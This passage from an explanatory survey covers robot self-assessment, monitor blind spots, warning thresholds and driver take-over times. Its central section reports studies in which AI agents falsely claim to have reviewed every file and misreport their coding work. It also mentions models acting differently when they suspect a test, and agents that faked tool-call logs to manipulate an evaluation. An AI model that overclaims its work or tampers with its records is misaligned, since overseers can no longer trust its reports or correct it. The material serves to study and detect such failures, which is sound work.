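Tracing consequences in detail helped in the last case, because a simpler system that disabled grasping after a failure would have left the robot unable to pick up either gear. The system's main delay came after the power cut, when the robot still estimated its chance of driving to the screw at 100 per cent until the first command failed.

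Thierauf and colleagues also showed 20 people videos of the robot with a jammed gripper, responding in five ways to a request to pick up the tray. The participants rated their trust in each on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Robot's response | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fails without comment | 2.33 |
| Fails, then reports that it can't pick up the tray | 2.73 |
| Fails, then explains that its gripper is jammed | 3.82 |
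| Declines in advance, then scoops up the tray when told to | 4.01 |
| Declines in advance and scoops up the tray on its own initiative | 4.53 |

The last three responses earned significantly more trust than the first two, with no significant differences among the three. An explanation therefore raised trust even when the robot still failed. But the study measured what people thought of the robot in short videos, not how accurate its forecasts were or whether people supervised it better.

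The demonstrations also used faults that the robot already had on record. It can start a new record when it meets an unfamiliar fault, but at first that record contains only the actions that led up to the failure, so the robot can't yet infer what else will go wrong.

### Shared blind spots

In all of these methods, a monitor can check only what its designer listed or what its training data covered. In the navigation test, Cao and colleagues listed the camera's position and angle among the assumptions but did not include a check for them. If someone had knocked the camera, the robot could have detected the problem only indirectly, perhaps from its poor progress. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, a rise in fuel prices leads the gang to save petrol by lying in ambush. The truck's designers might never have thought to include fuel prices in the model.

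Silence from a monitor is therefore easy to misread. In the earlier example, the robot had a 65 per cent chance of success. Suppose its monitor detects 90 per cent of broken assumptions and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound trips. If the monitor stays silent, the chance that the assumptions hold rises from 60 to 93 per cent, and the chance of success rises to 90 per cent. But the monitor's silence is no evidence for an assumption it doesn't check, because it would stay silent even if that assumption failed.

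A monitor built on the same model as the planner can also repeat the planner's errors, and running more simulations doesn't correct them. With 10,000 runs and a success rate of 95 per cent, random variation would usually move the result by less than half a percentage point, but if the model omits a broken lift, all 10,000 runs omit it too. Israelsen and colleagues warn that the data a machine bases its confidence on come largely from its own version of the task. They compare the problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to recognise their mistakes.

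Another layer of monitoring may not solve this. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that checks whether the assumption tracker's forecast is correct. This can correct errors that follow a recognisable pattern, but if neither layer has any information about the knocked camera, both can be wrong.

### Independent checks and their costs

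One way to improve a monitor is to give it a different source of information from the system it checks. Suppose a robot's camera system misses 10 of every 100 obstacles, and a second detector also misses 10. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 100 cases. But if both use the same camera, and glare hides the same eight obstacles from each, then both miss at least eight in 100, and the second detector adds very little. A camera-based driving system that checks its own images for glare has a similar problem, because glare has already degraded the images it uses for the check.

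The Tufts robot had a partly independent check. After trying to grasp an object, it looked at the table to see whether the object was still there, rather than relying on the gripper to have carried out its command. This took an extra step, and it revealed a failed grasp only after the attempt, without showing why it had failed.

Checks from outside the machine can help too. Israelsen and colleagues recommend comparing a machine's confidence with its actual results, using measures such as the Brier score. This can expose a model that is wrong in general, but only after enough tasks have ended, which may be too late for the current one. A person can sometimes check immediately, as the owner did by turning on the kitchen tap for the household robot, but only if someone is available.

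Extra sensors cost money, use power and need maintenance, and their readings can conflict. If a robot stops whenever either of two independent monitors raises an alarm, and each raises a false one on 5 per cent of trips, it will stop unnecessarily on nearly 10 per cent of trips. If it stops only when both do, it will miss problems that just one of them can detect. Monitors are also rarely fully independent. Fog, for example, can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

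Cao and colleagues point out that the effort spent on monitoring could instead go into making the robot better at its job. In the hospital example, a perfect monitor alone would identify the trips that were likely to fail but leave the robot's success rate at 65 per cent. A second lift that raised the chance of success after a broken assumption from 20 to 85 per cent would raise the overall rate to 91 per cent. But the robot would use the second lift only if it noticed that the first had stopped working.

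## Reporting accurately what work was done

The hospital robot could not have predicted at 15:30 that the lift would break down. Reporting finished work accurately should be easier, because the report describes the past and the system usually has a log of its own actions. Suppose someone asks an agent to review 100 files, and its log shows that it opened 41. If the agent reports that it read all 100, the report is wrong even though the correct figure was already in the log.

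This is overclaiming, which means reporting work that the system's own record shows it did not do. An overconfident forecast or a wrong stage report may come from misreading the situation, but an overclaim contradicts evidence the system already has. Overclaiming is also separate from the quality of the work, since an agent that opened 41 files might still find every fault in the code, and one that found no faults could describe its coverage accurately.

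### Measuring overclaiming

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced a test called OverclaimBench. It consists of five review tasks, each with defects that the researchers planted in the files:

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the configuration of a computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
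| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The tasks were feasible. No tools were broken, and each set of files fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models. The instructions did not pressure the agents to hide anything, and asked them to report how they had scoped their review.

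A program then checked each agent's log. It counted a file as "touched" if at least one line found in no other file had reached the agent or one of its subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work. Seeing a file's name was not enough. If any file remained untouched, a language model read the agent's report and judged how it had described its coverage:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
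|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes "misleading". Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs, and 80.4 per cent of those runs, or about 55 per cent of all runs, were misleading.

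In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payment service's 221 files and reported reading all 221, "not a sample". One of the 46 unopened files contained a defect that it missed.

Undisclosed gaps can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Models can also report partial work accurately. In one run, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

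The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59 per cent for Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose a gap.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4 per cent. Agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more, 76.8 per cent, so the false claims themselves did not cause the misses. Many of those disclosures came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. But someone who reads an honest report knows that defects may remain in the unread files.

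### The coverage measure, the judge and delegation

The coverage measure is lenient because it counts a whole file as read if the model read one line of it. GPT-5.6-sol read at least one line of all 240 proofs but only 57 per cent of the lines overall, and its report that it had read every proof counted as accurate. Among the runs that read at least one line of every file, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines. A stricter measure would therefore have found more false claims of complete reading.

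The "misleading" figure is easier to dispute. A reviewer may reasonably search for likely problems instead of opening every file, and might not think to list the files left out. The omission still matters because the instructions asked for the scope of the review, but it is less serious than a false statement. If only false statements are counted, the figure is 52.8 per cent of incomplete reviews.

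The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the agent's report and the list of touched files. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 per cent of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or just failed to mention the gap, so they hardly affected the misleading share. The judge was therefore consistent, but it could also have passed this check by consistently favouring one style of writing. The judge and the best-scoring model were both Claude models. However, the researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude Opus.

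The tasks were deliberately demanding, because simpler collections of files did not reliably lead to overclaiming. The overclaiming rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general.

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Six models did 600 runs under each condition:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
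| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty, which fairly describes the incomplete reviews. But a user would have received fewer misleading reports overall, because fewer reviews were incomplete. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have differed in kind from those that delegation completed.

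When a main agent delegates work, it usually receives a summary from each subagent, so it may repeat a false claim that only the subagent's log contradicts. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Misreports in real projects

Two studies of real programming work found the same problem outside tests. Their percentages describe different things, because the researchers selected their samples differently.

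In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had logged in public software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 that the logs supported. In 22.58 per cent of these episodes, the agent reported its own work inaccurately. Typically, it said that a feature worked or a test had passed, and the developer replied that this was untrue.

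This percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18 per cent of the sessions contain one of them. The true number of misreports could be higher, because the method can't find those that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without comment.

The share of complaints that were about self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, complaints overall became less frequent relative to the number of developer messages, so the rising share doesn't show that misreports became more common. When Tang and colleagues analysed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group.

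In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used two samples. For the first, they took misreports that Tang and colleagues had identified and kept those where the user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the error. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

| Category | Claims | Example |
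|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports a task as done when a required part is missing |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counts 14 items on a list of 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents a possible cause of a fault as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent credits a change to a different part of the program |

These figures describe errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Errors that are easy to notice are probably overrepresented.

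In one case of overstated success, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The developer then saw that the pull request still had conflicts. The pull request took its contents from a contributor's copy of the project, but the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy. After another failed attempt, the agent found the mistake, uploaded the work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

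The tests and the first upload were real, which made the report convincing. The agent's log showed where the work had gone, but someone still had to compare that with the location the pull request used. This case therefore involves misjudgement as well as misreporting. In the cases Yang and colleagues could trace, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded activity, with a median time of 5.6 minutes.

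The second sample gives a better idea of how common misreports are. Yang and colleagues started from 500 random sessions and examined one report from each where possible, which left 435 reports about work. Of these, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the records.

That category includes wrong explanations as well as overclaiming, and a long report counts even if only one of its claims is wrong. Yang and colleagues caution that the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate of how common such reports are across the whole collection. The developers were early users who had agreed to publish their logs, and each session contributed one report whatever its length.

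### Why agents overclaim

One explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Suppose a grader reads only the final report. An agent that reads 240 proofs gets the same mark as an agent that reads one and claims to have read 240. An agent that admits to reading only 74 may get a lower mark than either. Training on those marks would favour claiming to have done the work over doing it, especially when the work is long and the claim takes no effort.

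The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, whose o3 model made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported that it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. This is OpenAI's account of its own model, but OpenAI knew how the grading worked.

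The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, and 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading, so the change did not solve the problem for this kind of task. It may still have helped, but the benchmark cannot show whether it did because it did not include o3 for comparison. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to skipping part of a possible one.

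Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested whether rewards cause overclaiming. Tang and colleagues suggest rewards as one possible reason why misreports grew as a share of complaints while coding errors shrank. They could not determine a cause from the logs for nearly half of the misreports.

Smyth and colleagues also consider whether the training tasks were too easy. If the model always did the work it reported, no example would have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model that had learned only to claim completion would report accurately until it met a more tedious task. Fixing this would require harder examples as well as better-informed graders.

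Another explanation, that agents lose track during long work, fits the OverclaimBench results poorly. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Sonnet 5 had only one opened proof to keep track of. Agents do sometimes lose earlier information, though, so one that has opened 200 files might sincerely report 221. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3 per cent of all their episodes to this.

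A third possibility is default phrasing. Reviews usually include a sentence about what the reviewer read, and a model may produce the usual sentence without consulting its log. Smyth and colleagues found something similar when they gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly and reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step alone had none. The model had only one file to keep track of, so it may have described the proof it expected instead of the one it was given.

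Differences between models also suggest that habits of wording matter. When Grok-4.6 left files untouched, it falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8 per cent of cases and was silent about the gap in 65.9 per cent. Opus 5 made the false claim in 59 per cent of cases and was never silent. These differences are also compatible with the reward explanation, because the habits may have come from training. None of these results shows that an agent intended to deceive, and the definition of overclaiming doesn't require such intent.

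### What developers measure

Developers have begun to test for this themselves. They publish system cards, which describe the tests a model went through before release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the faults found in coding work.

Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the card for Claude Fable 5 as reporting that the model wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6 per cent of the time in a test of honesty, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The tests differ too much for the two results to be contradictory, but a low rate of dishonesty in one kind of report doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

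Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the company's best results so far on a broad audit of behaviour. Anthropic had extended its testing to longer tasks and impossible ones, and acknowledges that the testing still has limits. A good result on a broad audit does not measure how often a model falsely claims to have finished a task.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If agents report their work more carefully when they suspect a test, developers' tests will underestimate how often they misreport it.

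### Checking claims against records

Since the evidence for an overclaim is already in a log, someone else can look for it. The check has four steps:

1. Split the report into claims that a record could confirm or contradict.
2. For each claim, find the relevant record, such as a log of opened files, the output of a test or the current state of the program.
3. Make sure that the record concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim.
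4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unverified.

The third step is easy to neglect. These cases from Yang and colleagues each involved a genuine record that did not support the claim:

| Report | Record | What the record established |
|---|---|---|
| The code check was "all clean" | A line stating that the tool had checked 236 files | The check had run, but the line did not show whether it had found errors |
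| The new version was "deployed and healthy" | A successful health check | The previous version was healthy |
| A plugin should start normally | A successful test with a simulated connection | The plugin could start in isolation, though it hung when the user tried it |

An accurate report on the plugin would have described the isolated test and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

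Yang and colleagues automated the check with a system called FaithDetector. It uses GPT-6 Astra to extract claims from a report and compare them with the log, guided by the four categories of error. They compared it with the same model when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

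The test covered 2,356 claims. Judging from the published scores, about 480 were unfaithful, and FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of these and raised about 40 false alarms. One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more. FaithDetector caught this error, but the simple request did not. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim about a file that an installation program normally creates because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, although the log showed that the installation had succeeded.

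Yang and colleagues used their own annotations as the correct answers, and they acknowledge that these may share errors with the detector. They recommend the detector as an aid to human review but warn against using it carelessly in training, because an agent could learn to evade it or to write reports too vague to check. They suggest scoring reports separately from the work and penalising those that hide real progress as well as those that exaggerate it.

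A check on an agent's work is also only as reliable as the records it uses. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to manipulate an evaluation. The agents expected the scoring system to inspect their logs and tried out ways to alter them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs an agent therefore needs to store its logs where the agent can't change them.

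Even a complete and honest record doesn't show whether the work is good. In OverclaimBench, agents reported only 83.2 per cent of the defects for which they had read all the evidence. In one infrastructure review, Fable 5 accurately described which files it had read in full and which it had only searched. It had read the file with a disabled fraud alarm, but its report did not mention the alarm.

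## Warning people early enough to act

A log can prove that an agent skipped a file, but people usually read logs after the work is over. A useful warning must be correct, specific enough to act on, and early enough that the person who receives it can still change the result.

It is easy to overlook how specific a warning needs to be. Feltovich et al. describe Joe and a colleague who agree to meet at the AJAX car rental desk, in an airport that turns out to have four AJAX desks. Their message is correct and arrives in time, but they still can't find each other. If the hospital robot sends the nurse "delivery problem", she must find out what is wrong before she can help. A message such as "Lift broken, send a porter by 15:50" gives her the cause, a remedy and a deadline.

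### When a warning is worth sending

Let p be the probability that the attempt will fail, B the benefit of a timely warning if it would have failed, and C the cost of a false alarm. On average, a warning gains pB and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worth sending when:

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that when a sample misses the courier, hospital staff spend 100 minutes taking and processing a new one. Sending a porter takes ten minutes, five in each direction. A warning before a failure saves 100 − 10 = 90 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 10. The robot should therefore send a warning whenever the chance of failure is above a threshold of 10 / (90 + 10), or 10 per cent, even if the delivery will probably succeed. At a 20 per cent chance of failure, a warning saves 0.20 × 90 − 0.80 × 10 = 10 minutes on average.

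The rule works only if p is calibrated. An agent as overconfident as those Kaddour and colleagues tested would set p too low and often fail to warn people when it should.

### Lead time and response time

B also depends on whether the recipient can respond before the end of the lead time. If q is the chance of a response in time, the benefit shrinks from B to qB and the threshold rises to C / (qB + C). In the hospital, 15:50 is the last useful moment to send the porter. With made-up values of q, the thresholds are:

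| Warning sent | Lead time | Chance that the nurse responds in time | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:35 | 15 minutes | 100% | 10% |
| 15:45 | 5 minutes | 50% | 18% |
| 15:49 | 1 minute | 10% | 53% |
| 15:55 | None | 0% | 100% |

When the lead time is shorter than the response time, an alert has no benefit for this purpose, even if failure is certain. The nurse may still want to know at 15:55 that the sample has missed the courier, so that she can arrange a new one, but that is a different benefit with a later deadline.

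### False alarms when failures are rare

A detector can have low error rates and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 runs and 5 per cent of them fail. The detector catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Run succeeds | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

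Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or 32 per cent. Successful runs are so much more common than failures that false alarms on a tenth of them outnumber correct alarms on nearly all the failures. With the same detector, 79 per cent of alarms would be right if 30 per cent of runs failed, but only 8 per cent if 1 per cent of runs failed. As an agent improves, its alarms therefore become less trustworthy, unless the detector improves too.

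Whether 32 per cent is good enough depends on how much time a timely warning saves and how much a false alarm wastes. In the hospital, responding to an alarm saves time on average if the alarm has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. Over 1,000 trips, the alarms would save 45 × 90 − 95 × 10 = 3,100 minutes. If a timely warning saved only ten minutes, the same alarms would waste 500 minutes overall.

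The robot could also wait until it is more certain. Suppose that waiting cuts the false alarms from 95 to 15, but half of the correct warnings come too late. The saving falls to 22.5 × 90 − 15 × 10 = 1,875 minutes, so the earlier, less accurate alarm is better. If each false alarm wasted 40 minutes instead of ten, the early alarm would save 250 minutes and the late one 1,425.

These calculations assume that the nurse responds to every alarm the same way. If two of every three alarms are false, she may respond more slowly or stop responding, which would lower q for the real ones. Feltovich and colleagues likewise note that too many messages can harm progress and people's ability to judge it.

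### How long drivers take

Researchers studying automated driving have measured take-over time, which runs from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At Tempe, the operator got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less than the shortest of these averages.

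Comparisons within studies show what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only | 1.41 s faster |

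The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and also links alerts to faster responses. However, it associates traffic with shorter take-over times, while Zhang and colleagues associate it with longer ones.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time available. In the slowest condition, a 60-second countdown preceded the end of automated driving, and drivers took over after about 20 seconds. They may have been able to respond much sooner but seen no reason to, so designers can't treat these averages as the minimum time a driver needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

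An average is a poor target for another reason. Suppose that drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and the long tail of slow responses that is typical of reaction times. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, the share of drivers who respond too late is:

| Lead time | Too late |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41% |
| 5 seconds | 9% |
| 7 seconds | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |

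A warning timed for the average driver would come too late for four drivers in ten. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could take much longer than average, and that these outliers are the ones who crash. In the meta-analysis, conditions that slowed the average driver also widened the differences between drivers, so a phone probably delays the slowest drivers by more than 1.33 seconds.

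Take-over time also measures only the first action, which may be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review, which found that drivers took over better with more time. The review concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. Nearly all of these experiments used simulators, and participants knew they were in an experiment.

### A deadline with a fallback

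Regulators have had to choose a lead time for real cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand", and the transition phase lasts as long as the demand does.

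If the driver doesn't take over during this phase, the system must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as stopping the car. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand starts before beginning the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as reaching a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. The system can plan for an exit well over 10 seconds ahead, but if a load lands 50 metres ahead, the car reaches it in less than 1.4 seconds. A warning to the driver would not help then, so the regulation provides for an emergency manoeuvre by the system to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

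To shorten the response time, the regulation also requires the system to switch off whatever the driver is watching on the car's own screens when it issues a transition demand. This doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand, which caused one of the longest delays in the meta-analysis.

### Showing confidence before an alarm

An alarm gives people no information until it sounds. A display of the machine's changing confidence could let them prepare earlier. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who used a decision aid in a flight simulator to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current advice.

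The pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The other pilots saw a fixed figure, like Forecaster A's, which could not help them decide when to distrust the aid.

This benefit depends on the confidence figure being higher for good advice than for bad. Many of the language-model agents in earlier experiments could barely tell their successful attempts from their failures, so a live display of their forecasts would give a user little to act on. The pilots were also watching throughout the flight, whereas an agent's user may have left it to work alone.

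### Who should be told, and when silence is allowed

Even a well-timed warning fails if it goes to the wrong person. In the 2008 exercise with two people and seven robots, Feltovich and colleagues wrote rules for who should receive which message. Some of the rules authorised or prohibited actions. A robot could accept orders from its team leader or a higher authority, and could start actions itself, but it could not take orders from just anyone. Other rules obliged it to send messages:

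| Event | Who receives a message |
|---|---|
| The robot accepts an order | The person who gave it |
| The status of a continuous action changes, as when a searching robot finds its target | The person who requested the action |
| A requested action is completed, aborted or fails | The person who requested it |
| Someone above the team leader gives the robot an order | The team leader |
| The robot starts or finishes an action on its own initiative | The team leader |
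| A joint task is completed, aborted or fails | The other participants |
| The team abandons its goal | All team members |

The fourth rule protects someone who made no request. Without it, if the commander redirected a robot that the lieutenant was using, the lieutenant would see it drive off without knowing why. The last two rules resemble Cohen and Levesque's principle that an agent must tell its team when their goal has been achieved or has become impossible or irrelevant. A general rule like this saves programmers from writing a separate procedure for every possible breakdown.

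The rules let the robot stay silent when people could see the result. Someone steering a robot by remote control gives many small commands and sees the effect of each, so acknowledgements would only be a nuisance. The robot did not have to acknowledge these commands or report that it had carried them out. The same exception applied to questions, because the answer shows that the robot received the question. In both cases the robot still had to report a failure.

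Under these rules, silence after a command means success only if the robot and its radio are working, because a robot that has lost power is also silent. Feltovich and colleagues suggest regular automatic checks on every agent, a backup means of communication, and an agreed safe behaviour for any agent that loses contact.

The rules did not require a robot to report anything between accepting an order and finishing, aborting or failing. A robot could accept an order to search a building and then spend ten minutes with its wheels slipping on wet concrete without reporting a problem, because its status had not changed. Feltovich and colleagues wanted robots to signal when they were struggling or delayed, and were working on several behaviours that could supply this information.

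The threshold rule could define such a signal. The robot would estimate the chance that it won't finish in time for its result to be useful, and send a message when that chance exceeded C / (B + C). It would need a deadline, a calibrated forecast and an estimate of how much harm each kind of error does, none of which a rule about completed actions requires.

### What the recipient must be able to do

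The person who receives a warning also has to understand and influence the machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, organise the requirements for joint work under three headings. The hospital robot's broken lift shows why a warning needs all three:

- Observability means that each party can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status. The nurse has to know that the lift is broken and where the robot is.
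- Predictability means that each party's actions are predictable enough for the others to rely on. The nurse has to know whether the robot will wait at the lift or return to the ward.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does. The nurse has to be able to call the robot back or unlock its compartment.

If the sample is locked inside a robot that accepts no new orders, the porter can't carry it downstairs, so B is zero however early the warning arrives.

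Johnson and colleagues connect the three headings to the ten challenges that Klein, Woods and others set out in 2004 for making automation a "team player". Observability covers revealing one's status and intentions and interpreting other people's signals. Predictability relies on an agreement to work together and on adequate models of the other participants. Directability includes taking instructions and, in a broader sense, negotiating goals. Another challenge is managing attention so that important signals stand out from routine ones. Fixed alarm thresholds do this poorly, as Norman had also warned.

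The last of the ten challenges is to limit the effort that coordination takes. Johnson and colleagues therefore want designers to provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as the work needs. To find out how much that is, a designer lists the subtasks and rates how well each party can do each one and how much the others could help. For example, if a robot sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug that a person would recognise easily, the robot needs a way to show the person what its camera sees, and the person needs a way to answer. A subtask needs no such channel if the robot always does it well and nobody could help with it.

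A question can also be a kind of warning. Johnson and colleagues start from a system Fong designed in 2001, in which a robot asked its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" The question was specific enough for the operator to answer at once. If no answer came in time, perhaps because the operator was busy, the robot decided for itself.

### Teammates as monitors

A struggling machine may be unable to send a warning, but its teammates can sometimes notice the problem. Kaminka and Tambe studied how to automate this in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*. They used the simulated attack team that had failed to notice that one aircraft had missed its way-point. The team had a scout helicopter and two attackers. Each monitoring agent watched the others, inferred which plan they were following, and checked whether the whole team was following the same one.

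Behaviour doesn't always reveal the plan. An attacker that has landed may be waiting at the way-point as planned, or may have received an order to halt. A scout flying ahead may be looking for the enemy, or may not have noticed the way-point. The monitor therefore lists every plan that fits the observed behaviour, and needs a rule for choosing among the combinations of plans.

One rule chooses the combination in which the team agrees most. It never raises a false alarm, because if the team agrees, full agreement is among the possible combinations and the monitor chooses it. The opposite rule chooses the combination with the most disagreement and never misses a real disagreement. Both guarantees assume that the true plan is always on the monitor's list.

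Kaminka and Tambe proved that no fixed rule based only on the degree of agreement can provide both guarantees. Suppose a monitor is following plan 1, and a helicopter looks the same whether it is following plan 1 or plan 2. The two agree if the helicopter is following plan 1 and disagree if it is following plan 2. A fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases because the observations are the same, so it must be wrong in one of them.

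They applied the rules to eight versions of the missed way-point. In six, the team disagreed about the plan, and in two it did not:

| Monitor and rule | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, assuming agreement where possible | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| One attacker, assuming disagreement where possible | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| The scout, assuming agreement where possible | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

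The attacker that assumed disagreement raised an alarm every time, so its alarms carried no information. It could do better by applying both rules. When they gave the same answer, that answer was certainly right, so the attacker would need to check by other means, such as a radio call, only in the four versions where they differed. If it cannot check, the choice between the rules depends on B and C. If a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm, the rule that assumes disagreement may be the better choice despite its extra alarms.

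The scout did better because it could tell from the attackers' behavior whether they had changed plan. They land when they reach the way-point and keep flying if they miss it. Kaminka and Tambe proved a general version of this result. If, for any two plans, at least one team member behaves visibly differently under each, and everyone watches these key members, then whenever the team disagrees about the plan, at least one agent will detect it, without false alarms. A designer could try to meet this condition by giving some member a distinctive action in each plan.

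A correct alarm may still not identify the cause of the problem. In another set of trials, the scout found the enemy and called the two attackers forward, but neither attacker received the message. The scout correctly detected that they were following a different plan, but wrongly concluded that headquarters had ordered them to halt. Someone who acted on that explanation might have contacted headquarters instead of repeating the call.

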